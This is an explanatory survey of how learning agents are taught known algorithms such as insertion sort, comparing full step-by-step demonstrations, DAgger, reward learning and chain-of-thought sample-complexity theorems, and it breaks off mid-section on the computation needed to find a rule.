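# Teaching a Learning Agent a Known Algorithm: Step-by-Step Supervision, Trial and Error, and the Guidance Between Them

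## What does it mean to teach an algorithm to a learning agent?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, exact enough for a machine to follow. Long division is one, and so is the method a navigation program uses to find the shortest route. A programmer usually gives a computer an algorithm by writing it as code. Another way is to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, to carry out the procedure. Training adjusts the parameters gradually in response to examples, corrections or rewards, and whoever supplies these has to decide how much of the procedure to reveal.

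A teacher can show every step of every worked example, or only mark final answers right or wrong. Researchers have tried both, and many mixtures of the two. Some work with small networks built for the purpose, in a field called neural algorithmic reasoning. Others work with language models, the networks behind chatbots, which can carry out an algorithm by writing its steps as text.

### Why teach a network what a computer can already do?

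An ordinary computer can sort a list perfectly without any training, so teaching a network to sort needs some other purpose. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, acknowledge that sorting is a solved problem and use it as a controlled test of what a network learns. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 procedures from a standard textbook and takes its name from the initials of the textbook's authors. The paper explains why algorithms suit this kind of test. Experimenters can generate as many examples as they like, make the inputs larger, and construct awkward cases on purpose. They also know the process that produced each answer, which nobody knows for the labels on a set of photographs.

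*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), a version of the benchmark for language models, draws new test problems for every evaluation, so a model cannot score well by remembering old ones. Its evaluators also switched off code tools, because a model allowed to run programs could run a textbook sorting algorithm.

The practical reason to teach an agent a known algorithm is that real data is messy. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a driver looking for the best route. A shortest-path algorithm needs one number for the cost of each road, so someone has to combine traffic, weather and accidents into that number. If the numbers are wrong, the algorithm finds the best route for those numbers, which may not be the best real route. A neural network could estimate the costs and pass them to the ordinary algorithm,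 but that algorithm's output changes in discrete jumps. A tiny change in one cost usually leaves the route the same, so training gets no signal about how to improve the estimate. Even if training worked, reducing each road's conditions to a single number would lose information.

A network that has learned the algorithm can use richer internal representations, with many numbers for each road, and training can adjust the whole network at once. But its answers are no longer guaranteed to be correct. Numeroso's case therefore depends on whether the network behaves like the algorithm, which only experiments can determine.

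### Insertion sort as states and actions

Card players often use insertion sort to order a hand without knowing its name. The procedure goes through a list of numbers from left to right and moves each one left until the number before it is no larger or it reaches the start of the list. On the list 5, 2, 4 it runs as follows.

| Step | List before | Comparison | Action | List after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
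| 1 | 5, 2, 4 | 5 is larger than 2 | swap | 2, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 4 | 5 is larger than 4 | swap | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 2 is not larger than 4 | stop | 2, 4, 5 |

Each row is a step. A state is everything the algorithm has to keep track of between steps; *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes it as the intermediate outcome after an execution step. The state includes more than the list, which is 2, 4, 5 both before and after step 3. Before that step the algorithm still has to check the 4 against a neighbour, and afterwards it is finished. Mylonas and Spyropoulos track this with three markers, one for the position the sorting has reached, one for the number being moved and one for its left neighbour. The trace is the full record of states and actions on one input.

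Researchers record traces at different levels of detail. Veličković and colleagues store one state per insertion and leave out the comparisons, because their networks can examine all positions at once and find the right slot in a single step. For the list 5, 2, 4, their method would record only the change to 2, 5, 4 and then to 2, 4, 5. CLRS-Text keeps only the changing list, without the markers, so that traces fit into the limited text a small language model can process.

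An agent is a learner that observes a state and chooses an action, after which its surroundings return a new state and sometimes a reward. The slides for Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, open with this loop. The agent chooses using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Once an agent has learned insertion sort, its policy assigns nearly all the probability to "swap" at steps 1 and 2 above and to "stop" at step 3. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

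*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) recasts algorithms on graphs (networks of points and links) in these terms. At each step, the agent only picks a point, and fixed code then performs the update. This builds part of the algorithm into the set-up, which is an instance of learning bias.

### What the teacher can reveal

Guidance is any information the agent gets about how to carry out the algorithm, beyond a judgement of its final answer. The table lists the forms of teaching roughly from most to least revealing.

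| What the agent receives | On the list 5, 2, 4 |
|---|---|
| The full trace | All three comparisons, with the actions and states |
| The teacher's next action in a state the agent has reached | The agent has wrongly swapped 2 and 4 and holds 5, 4, 2; the teacher's action is to swap 5 and 4 |
| One intermediate state, as a hint | "The list passes through 2, 5, 4" |
| A prefix | Step 1, already done; the agent carries on from there |
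| Partial credit | One third of a point for each number in its final place |
| The right answer | 2, 4, 5 |
| A pass or fail mark | 1 if the agent's final list is 2, 4, 5, otherwise 0 |

The order is only approximate, because a teacher who responds in every state the agent reaches may give it more information than a single trace contains, and a prefix that stops just short of the end reveals more than a single hint. A pass or fail mark contains no guidance, and the right answer gives the agent a target but no method for reaching it.

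The teacher's next action covers something that a trace leaves out. Correct execution never passes through 5, 4, 2, so an agent that has studied only the trace has no example of what to do there. A hint and a prefix can contain the same list and still differ in use: an agent with the hint has to find its own way to 2, 5, 4, whereas an agent with the prefix starts from it. (Veličković and colleagues use the word "hints" for the whole series of intermediate states. Here that series is part of the trace, and a hint is a piece of information about part of the solution.)

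Partial credit for each number in its final place can reward a wrong step as much as a right one. The starting list, 5, 2, 4, has no number in its final place. The correct first swap gives 2, 5, 4, which earns a third of a point because the 2 is in place. The wrong first swap gives 5, 4, 2, which also earns a third because the 4 is in place, although this list is further from being sorted. If the teacher rewards each step with the change in score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. The policy that earns the most reward therefore still ends with a sorted list, but the rewards along the way do not distinguish insertion sort from other ways of sorting the list.

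Partial credit can nevertheless decide whether an agent learns anything. Schutz and colleagues used rewards to train agents to perform breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. The agents succeeded every time when the reward depended on the share of points whose distance from the start was already correct. When only a complete correct solution earned a reward, one of five training runs reached 100% and the other four stayed at 0%. On the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, no run exceeded 40% with any of the rewards they tried. They recommend imitation wherever an expert's traces exist.

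### Two training objectives

Training needs a quantity to increase. With demonstrations, which are traces that a teacher produces for the agent to copy, the usual quantity is the log-likelihood of the teacher's actions:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, T for the number of steps, $s_t$ for the state at step t of the teacher's trace and $a_t$ for the teacher's action there. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the agent's policy gives that action. Its logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the input is 5, 2, 4 and the agent gives the three correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. It then reproduces the whole trace with probability 0.36, and L is the logarithm of 0.36, about −1.02. Because the slope of log p is 1/p, training puts the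 most weight on the step with probability 0.5.

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network this way on traces of addition, sorting and other tasks. At each step the network had to predict which subroutine to call next, with which arguments, and whether to stop. It could use earlier steps as well as the current one, because the current observation does not always determine what to do next. Reed and de Freitas present the method as a trade-off in which the network trains on far fewer examples than usual, but each contains much more information.

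Without demonstrations, the agent makes its own attempts, or rollouts, and training increases their expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim m_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,z)\,]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average. The input x, here a list to sort, comes from a distribution ρ of possible inputs. A rollout is written z, and $m_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the agent produces z when given x. The reward r(x, z) is 1 if the rollout ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The inner average is therefore the agent's pass rate on x, written $p_\theta(x)$.

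To increase J, the trainer samples N rollouts for an input and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log m_\theta(z_i\mid x)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $z_i$ and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. *RL2ML* (2026) identifies this form as the basis of policy-gradient methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning of language models. The formula looks much like training on demonstrations, since it too raises the log-probability of a sequence of actions, but the agent has written the sequences itself and only the successful ones count. A rollout that begins with the wrong swap and recovers later counts as much as a perfect run of insertion sort. If all N rollouts fail, the sum is zero and the agent learns nothing from that input. An agent that guesses an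 order at random sorts three different numbers one time in six, and 16 different numbers about one time in 21 trillion.

The trainer can use the right answer in two ways, depending on how the agent produces its own. If a network produces its answer in one continuous computation, the trainer can learn from answers by using 2, 4, 5 as a target, and the gradient flows back from the target through the whole computation. If the agent samples discrete actions on the way, the gradient cannot pass back through them, because there is no action halfway between "swap" and "stop". The trainer can then only judge the result of each attempt, which is learning by reward.

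*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares expected reward with the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$, the quantity that learning from answers would increase. The two have the same gradient for each input, except that the logarithm multiplies it by $1/p_\theta(x)$. An input that the agent solves once in a hundred attempts gets a weight of 100, and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. Under expected reward both have a weight of 1, so hard inputs have less influence on training. The paper also proves that the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log m_\theta(z\mid x)$ over successful rollouts alone. Dividing the sum above by the number of successes instead of N therefore brings learning by reward closer to learning from answers as N grows.

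The same comparison uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where p is the pass rate for a single attempt, so an agent with a pass rate of 10% has a pass@10 of about 65%. Maximizing expected reward optimizes only pass@1, while maximizing its logarithm amounts to optimizing a weighted mixture of pass@k over all values of k.

### Three standards of success

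The least demanding standard is that the agent gives right answers on new inputs of the same kind and size as those it trained on. Veličković and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 runs of each algorithm, using 16-item inputs, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. One design, in which every item exchanges messages with every other, scored above 90% on nearly all of a group of eight representative algorithms that included insertion sort.

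Right answers are harder to get on longer inputs. The ability to get them is called length generalisation, and an algorithm has it automatically, since the rule for sorting three numbers also sorts three thousand. When Veličković and colleagues tested the same design on inputs of 64 items, it averaged 45% across the types of algorithm and 12% on sorting. These scores count correct labels for individual items, so they overstate how often the networks solve a whole problem. Schutz and colleagues point out that one wrong label can spoil an entire solution. If a network gets each of 64 items right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only about 4% of the time.

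Faithful execution requires the agent to compute its answers through the same intermediate steps as the intended algorithm. Right answers alone can't show that a network performs insertion sort, because every correct sorting method turns 5, 2, 4 into 2, 4, 5. The network may have learned a shortcut, a different procedure that gives right answers in training. CLRS-Text scores only the final list, so it measures the first two standards but not faithful execution. Mylonas and Spyropoulos score the intermediate states separately from the sorted result.

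A matching trace is better evidence, but one input is rarely enough. Bubble sort sweeps through a list from left to right repeatedly, swapping any neighbours that are out of order. On 5, 2, 4, it makes the same three comparisons as insertion sort, in the same order. The two differ on the longer list 5, 2, 4, 1, but not until the third comparison, where insertion sort compares 2 with 4 and bubble sort compares 5 with 1.

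## What does an agent learn from complete demonstrations?

A complete demonstration records every action of the intended algorithm, so the learner does not have to discover the algorithm itself. It only has to reproduce the action the teacher would take in each state, including states in new problems. In 2015 Reed and de Freitas designed the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) for this kind of training, and later researchers used it to study when a copied procedure keeps working on longer inputs.

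### The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

An NPI carries out a task by calling programs, which can call other programs, much as ordinary software does. A core network selects the next step, a memory stores the programs, and an encoder turns the current view of the task into numbers for the core. Each program in the memory consists of a short key, which identifies it, and a longer list of numbers called an embedding. The same core runs every program, and it behaves differently for addition and sorting because it receives a different embedding for each.

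At each step, the core takes in the embedding of the current program, the program's arguments and the encoded view of the task. It outputs a decision on whether to stop, a key for the next program, and arguments for that program. The system then calls the program whose key in the memory is the closest match. During the call, the system sets aside the caller's working memory and gives the called program a blank one, then restores the caller's when the called program ends. One program, ACT, calls no other program and acts directly on the task, for example by moving a pointer or writing a digit.

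For addition, the task is a grid with four rows: the two numbers, the carried digits and the answer. Each row has a pointer, which starts in the right-hand column, and the core sees only the four values under the pointers. The top-level program, ADD, alternates between ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves all the pointers one place left. A trained NPI produced this trace for 96 + 125:

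| Column | What ADD1 does | What LSHIFT does |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 5 = 11: writes 1 in the answer, moves the carry pointer left, writes 1, moves it back | Moves all four pointers left |
| Tens | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12: writes 2 in the answer and carries 1 in the same way | Moves all four pointers left |
| Hundreds | 1 + 1 = 2: writes 2 in the answer | Moves all four pointers left |

Training raised the log-likelihood of the teacher's calls, and the network received the correct earlier calls as input at every step. This method, called teacher forcing, can hide mistakes that appear only when the network runs on its own. One long demonstration supplies many training examples, because each call to a subprogram is an example for that subprogram.

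Reed and de Freitas compared the NPI with a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one sequence and writes another without calling any programs. The two had the same number of layers and units and trained on 64 examples of bubble sort for each list length from 2 to 20. The NPI sorted lists of up to about 60 numbers, while the other network failed beyond 25. On lists of 20 numbers, the NPI was almost perfect after eight examples, and the other network needed more than 250 to sort well. Beyond 60 numbers, the NPI moved its pointers across the list for the wrong number of steps, which suggests that counting was its weak point.

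On addition, the NPI trained on sums of 1 to 20 digits and was right at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. But comparing it with the sequence-to-sequence network does not isolate the effect of the traces. One version of that network received the digits in reverse order, lined up by column, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. It worked on sums of up to just over 2,000 digits, using twice as many examples and no traces. Another version had to read all the columns before answering, and it barely worked beyond five digits. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the right digits available at each step. The traces taught the NPI to get those digits itself by moving its pointers.

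The division into programs also let the NPI build on what it had already learned. Reed and de Freitas taught a trained NPI to find the largest number in a list by calling bubble sort and then moving the pointers to the right-hand end. They adjusted only the embeddings of the two new programs. The NPI learned the new task perfectly and remained as accurate on the old ones.

All of this depended on a supply of traces, although a successor called AlphaNPI finds its own traces by search. *Learning compositional programs with arguments and sampling* (De Toni, Erculiani and Passerini, 2021) extended AlphaNPI to quicksort.

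### Recursive traces and a proof of correctness

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that networks like the NPI fail on long inputs because they pick up irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. In the original addition traces, ADD loops over the columns and carries its working memory from one to the next. A longer sum can therefore put that memory in states that never occurred in training.

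Cai and colleagues kept the NPI's design and changed the traces. In their version, ADD handles one column, shifts the pointers and calls itself, which makes it recursive. Every call starts with a blank working memory, so a 5,000-digit sum becomes a series of short problems that all look alike to the core. They rewrote three other algorithms in the same way, including quicksort, which splits a list into smaller and larger numbers and sorts each part by the same method, and topological sort, which puts the points of a graph in an order that respects the direction of every link. The recursive and non-recursive traces for topological sort contained the same basic moves and writes, and differed only in how these were grouped into calls.

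| Algorithm | Training traces | Test size | Original traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 4, on lists of 5 | 11 | 73% | 100% |
| | | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 1, on a graph of 5 points | 5 | 7% | 100% |
| | | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 3, on lists of 6 or 7 | 8 | 7% | 100% |
| | | 70 | 0% | 100% |

On addition, both kinds of trace gave correct results at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. With the recursive traces, Cai and colleagues could also prove that the network would be right on longer sums.

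The proof relies on the fact that one call to a recursive program lasts for a limited number of steps, and that the core sees only a few values at each step. The number of different situations it can meet within a call is therefore finite. Let V be the set of all sequences of inputs that can arise within a single call when the correct program P runs on any valid problem. Let M be the trained network. The condition to check is

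$$M(i)=P(i)\quad\text{for every } i\in V$$

If it holds, the network takes the correct first step. That step leads to a state the correct program would also reach, so the next input sequence is again in V and the next step is correct too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, including the decision to make another recursive call, for problems of any length.

Cai and colleagues then ran each network on a set of problems that together produce every sequence in V. Addition required 20,181 problems to cover every possible pair of neighbouring columns in numbers of equal length. Topological sort required 73 graphs. Quicksort required only one list of ten numbers, because the core receives the results of a few comparisons, not the numbers themselves. For bubble sort, they had to replace the numbers with comparison results in the same way to make the set of cases manageable. The networks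 trained on recursive traces passed every check.

This is stronger evidence than a high test score. The networks make the same calls as the correct program on every valid input, so they meet the standards of both faithful execution and length generalisation. However, the method needs a finite list of situations, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it would not work for inputs such as images or speech. It also does not work for the original traces, because working memory carries over through loops of any length and can reach an unlimited number of states.

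### How errors compound

Most trained networks have no such proof and make occasional mistakes. Suppose a learner gets 99% of steps right, its errors are independent, and one error spoils the result. It finishes 100 steps correctly with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.004%. To finish 1,000 steps correctly half the time, the learner would need an error rate of about 0.07% per step.

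A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely by taking the learner to a state that no demonstration contains, such as the list 5, 4, 2 in the earlier example. The 99% accuracy was measured on the teacher's states, so the learner may do much worse from there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical bound for this problem, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states on the teacher's own runs. Over T steps, the total expected cost C satisfies

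$$C(\text{learner})\le C(\text{teacher})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance that the learner leaves the teacher's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it can lose up to 1 per step, or T in total, so its expected loss from leaving the path is at most T²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the expected loss.

Some problems do behave like this. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner is trained to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous prediction. One wrong prediction makes all the following ones wrong, until a second error cancels the first. With an error rate of 1% in training, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected errors in a sequence of 100, compared with one if errors did not spread.

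### Asking the teacher about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The trainer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then attempts the task, and the teacher supplies the correct action for every state it reaches, including those it reached by mistake. The trainer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the trainer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

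For a policy with error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$C(\text{learner})\le C(\text{teacher})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. (The guarantee for DAgger adds a term that does not grow with T.) If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost of errors grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. In sorting, a wrong swap adds little to the total cost when one more swap undoes it, but ending the run too early leaves the list unsorted.

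Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. With human demonstrations alone, more laps of data did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well in advance, so its demonstrations never included a character standing right next to an obstacle.

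The benefit was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a wrong prediction only gave the network a wrong previous letter as input for predicting the next one. DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%.

This method is more convenient with a known algorithm as the teacher than with a human expert, who has to label every new state by hand. A sorting program, for example, can label states immediately, provided that its rules cover the ones the learner reaches.

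### A less pessimistic bound

The T² bound starts from an average error rate per step and allows for the worst possible distribution of those errors. An error rate of 1% could mean that nearly two-thirds of 100-step runs contain a mistake, or that one run in a hundred has an error at every step and the other 99 are perfect.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore counted runs that depart from the teacher at any point, instead of counting wrong steps. Until the first departure, the learner and the teacher pass through the same states. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether one follows the teacher's runs or the learner's, and the analysis no longer has to allow for a shift to unfamiliar states. Training on the log-likelihood of whole traces limits this chance directly. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state,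 Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{learner})\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is the expected total reward, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, there are 1,000 possible policies, and δ is 0.05. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner's success rate is at most about 8.5 percentage points below the teacher's, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the possible loss grows in proportion to T rather than its square.

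The result requires a learner that can represent the teacher's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. A learner with separate parameters for each step has far more possible policies, and the T² growth can return. It can also return if the teacher acts at random and every step earns a reward. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the teacher, the bound can again depend on the number of steps. A fixed procedure such as insertion sort is deterministic, so the main doubt is whether the network can represent it.

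Under the same conditions, asking the teacher extra questions is not guaranteed to help. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which the loss grows in proportion to T for every method, with or without questions. Questions can still help in some cases, for example when the teacher's first action is hard to copy but a mistake in copying it is easy to correct afterwards. A learner that can ask about its own mistakes then needs far fewer examples.

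Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between learner and teacher did not widen as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. It did widen in the task closest to executing an algorithm, where a small language model had to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex policy for longer sequences. A rough measure of the teacher network's complexity also rose with length.

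The bound also assumes that training and test runs have the same length, so it does not cover a network that learns from 20-digit sums and then has to add 3,000-digit numbers. Cai and colleagues' check covers that case.

### Doing better than the teacher

An agent that copies a procedure perfectly can do no better than the procedure itself. Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) examined this limit in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* by measuring how many steps an agent takes. Their network had no working memory. It received comparisons between a few positions in a list and chose instructions such as "swap this number with the next" or "move this pointer".

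A network trained on a teacher's traces usually became a perfect copy of the teacher within very few rounds. One network trained on lists of 10 to 20 numbers then sorted lists of 1,000 without failure. Sorting a list that long takes hundreds of thousands of steps, so compounding error is not inevitable. But a network that copies insertion sort still needs as many steps as insertion sort does.

Li and colleagues then trained new agents by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every step until the list was sorted. They also kept some imitation. As in DAgger, they asked the teacher for its action in each state the agent reached, but they gave imitation a weight of only 0.001 in the training objective. This sped up learning while leaving the agent free to depart from the teacher. The table gives the average number of steps for each agent. All of these agents sorted every test list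 of these sizes correctly.

| Method | 50 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort (teacher) | 1,276 | 501,052 |
| Rewards with imitation of insertion sort | 1,229 | 500,057 |
| Rewards alone, same instructions | 1,764 | 748,785 |
| Quicksort (teacher) | 789 | 27,634 |
| Rewards with imitation of quicksort | 728 | 25,635 |
| Rewards alone, same instructions | 1,316 | 502,036 |

The agents that combined rewards and imitation took fewer steps than their teachers, but the margins were modest. For insertion sort on 1,000 numbers, the agent took 0.2% fewer steps. It had little room to improve because it could only swap neighbours. Li and colleagues prove that any such method needs an average of n(n − 1)/4 swaps for n numbers in random order. For 1,000 numbers that is 249,750 swaps, about half of all the steps the agent took. With the quicksort instructions, which include function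 calls and swaps between distant positions, the agent took 7% fewer steps than its teacher. The reduction was 8% on lists of 100,000 numbers, although the agent had trained on lists of only 30 to 50.

Agents trained with rewards alone also learned to sort correctly, but they found slow methods. On 1,000 numbers, the one with the quicksort instructions took about 20 times as many steps as the matching agent that could consult the teacher. The teacher therefore helped mainly by leading the agent to a fast kind of algorithm, which the agent could then refine using rewards.

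The agent's advantage over its teacher did not always last on larger problems. When finding a number in a sorted list, the agent taught by binary search averaged 7.0 steps on lists of 50, against 9.2 for binary search itself. On lists of 1,000 it still gave the right answer every time, but it took 85.8 steps, against 21.8 for the teacher, because training had adapted it to short lists. Imitation could also make results worse. In a packing problem whose teacher tried every combination in turn, an agent trained with rewards alone did better than one trained with both rewards and imitation. The rewards-only agent found solutions about as good as the teacher's in a fifth of the steps.

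These comparisons count steps, not time, and each step requires running the neural network. Testing the quicksort agent on 100 lists of 100,000 numbers took three days.

The agents that beat the teacher also lacked a proof that they would sort every list. Li and colleagues note that they could prove a pure copy correct as Cai and colleagues did, by checking that it takes the teacher's action for every possible input. This check does not apply to the agents trained with rewards, because they no longer take the teacher's actions.

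## Is it worth showing the steps as well as the answers?

The demonstrations in the last section gave the learner both the steps and the answer. When people already know the algorithm, a program can easily record the steps. Theorems published since 2025 mostly support including them, because steps can greatly reduce the number of examples or the amount of computation a learner needs. But in experiments on the CLRS benchmark, networks often handled large inputs better when trained without the steps.

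### One rule, applied repeatedly

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up the comparison that later theorems build on. A rule takes a string of tokens and returns one more token. Starting from a prompt, the procedure applies the same rule T times, adding each new token to the end of the string before the next step. The last token is the answer, and the T tokens together form the trace, which these papers call a chain of thought, or CoT.

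The learner has a class of candidate rules that includes the true one. It receives random prompts, either with full traces or with answers only, and then predicts the answers to new prompts from the same source. The theorems give the number of examples that keeps its error rate below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) analyses a class of rules that makes the difference easy to see. Each rule has a hidden string of 0s and 1s. If the prompt matches the start of the hidden string, the rule outputs the string's next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose T is 3 and the hidden string begins 000101. The learner knows the first three bits but not the next three.

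| Prompt | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Each answer reveals one unknown bit, so a learner that sees only answers needs all three prompts. But the trace for the prompt 000 reveals all three bits.

The gap widens as the procedure gets longer. Suppose T is 1,000 and prompts range from 1 to 1,000 zeros, with every length equally likely. A trace that starts from k zeros reveals the first k unknown bits, which is enough to answer every prompt up to that length. After 19 traces, the longest prompt has about 950 zeros on average, so the learner can answer about 95% of prompts. With answers only, it would need about 3,000 examples to do as well. If T were a million, it would need about three million answers, but still only 19 traces.

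### How the number of examples grows with length

The VC dimension is a standard measure of how varied a class of rules is. It is the largest number of prompts for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For a single step, the hidden-string class has a VC dimension of only 1. For example, no rule can output 1 for both the prompts 0 and 00, because a rule that outputs 1 for 0 has a hidden string starting 01 and must output 0 for 00. After T steps, however, the answers to the T prompts can form any pattern, and the VC dimension is T.

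Joshi and colleagues proved that when a learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T, the number of steps, and that some classes need that many. Hanneke and colleagues showed that almost any slower growth is possible, including none at all. They get these slower rates by allowing 1s only at certain positions in the hidden string. If these positions are far apart, a run of T steps passes few informative bits, and the learner needs fewer examples.

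With full traces, the length of the procedure need not matter. Joshi and colleagues had proved that the number of examples grows at most with the logarithm of T, and Hanneke and colleagues removed this dependence, although their bound can be much larger for some classes. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved the best possible rate. For rules with two tokens, the number of examples is

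$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where d is the VC dimension of the single-step rule and O hides a constant factor. This is also the number needed to learn one step, so learning to produce a whole trace takes no more examples than learning to produce a single token. A longer trace has more places to go wrong, but it also contains more examples of the same rule. Foster and colleagues' bound for copying a teacher behaved similarly. Li counts a trace as wrong if any token in it is wrong, so the guarantee covers the steps as well as the answer.

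Li's method is far too slow to use, because for every new prompt it considers all the traces that the candidate rules could produce. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for two tokens with a simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and chooses each token by majority vote. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, 16 predictors are enough. A single predictor that fits every training trace can need a number of examples that grows with log T, because it may go wrong at a different step on each new prompt. Voting helps because different predictors tend to go wrong in different places.

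Seeing the steps does not help with every class of rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) counts the mistakes of a learner that receives prompts one at a time from an adversary. For rules whose single steps are learnable in this setting, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically with length if the learner sees only answers, and does not grow with length if it also sees the steps. But for linear thresholds, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a set level, the worst case is of order d² whether or not the learner sees the steps.

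### CoT information

These bounds cover the worst case for a whole class. A teacher with a particular algorithm and a particular way of recording it may want to know how much its steps reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how well the steps separate the true rule from candidates that give wrong answers. For two candidates h₁ and h₂, they define

$$I(h_1,h_2)=-\log \Pr[\,h_1\text{ and }h_2\text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\,]$$

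where the probability is over random inputs. The CoT information at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest value of I between the true rule and any candidate that answers wrongly on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It therefore depends on the wrong candidate that is hardest to rule out.

A candidate of this kind matches the true rule on one random example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, and on m independent examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. If there are N candidates, the chance that any of the bad ones survives is at most N times this. Keeping that chance below δ requires

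$$m=\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each wrong one gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs but takes different steps from the correct one on 50% of inputs. An example with steps then provides −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 of information, compared with −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for an example with only the answer. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs 15 examples with steps or 986 with only answers.

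The benefit can be zero, if the steps have nothing to do with how the answer depends on the input, or unlimited, if they spell out the whole rule so that one example is enough. When the class contains the true rule, I(ε) is never less than ε, so including the steps cannot make the guarantee worse. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that the number of examples needed cannot in general be much smaller than 1/I(ε). In their simulations, I(ε) closely predicted how many examples learners needed.

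CoT information measures only how much the steps help a learner get answers right. Bubble sort never gives a wrong answer, so it does not count as a bad candidate when the true rule is insertion sort, even though its steps differ. A learner that must carry out one particular sorting method may therefore need to be shown steps that have no value by this measure.

### The computation needed to find the rule

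A learner may have enough examples to identify the rule but no practical way to find it. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for a finite class of N rules, the learner needs at most

$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log N+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

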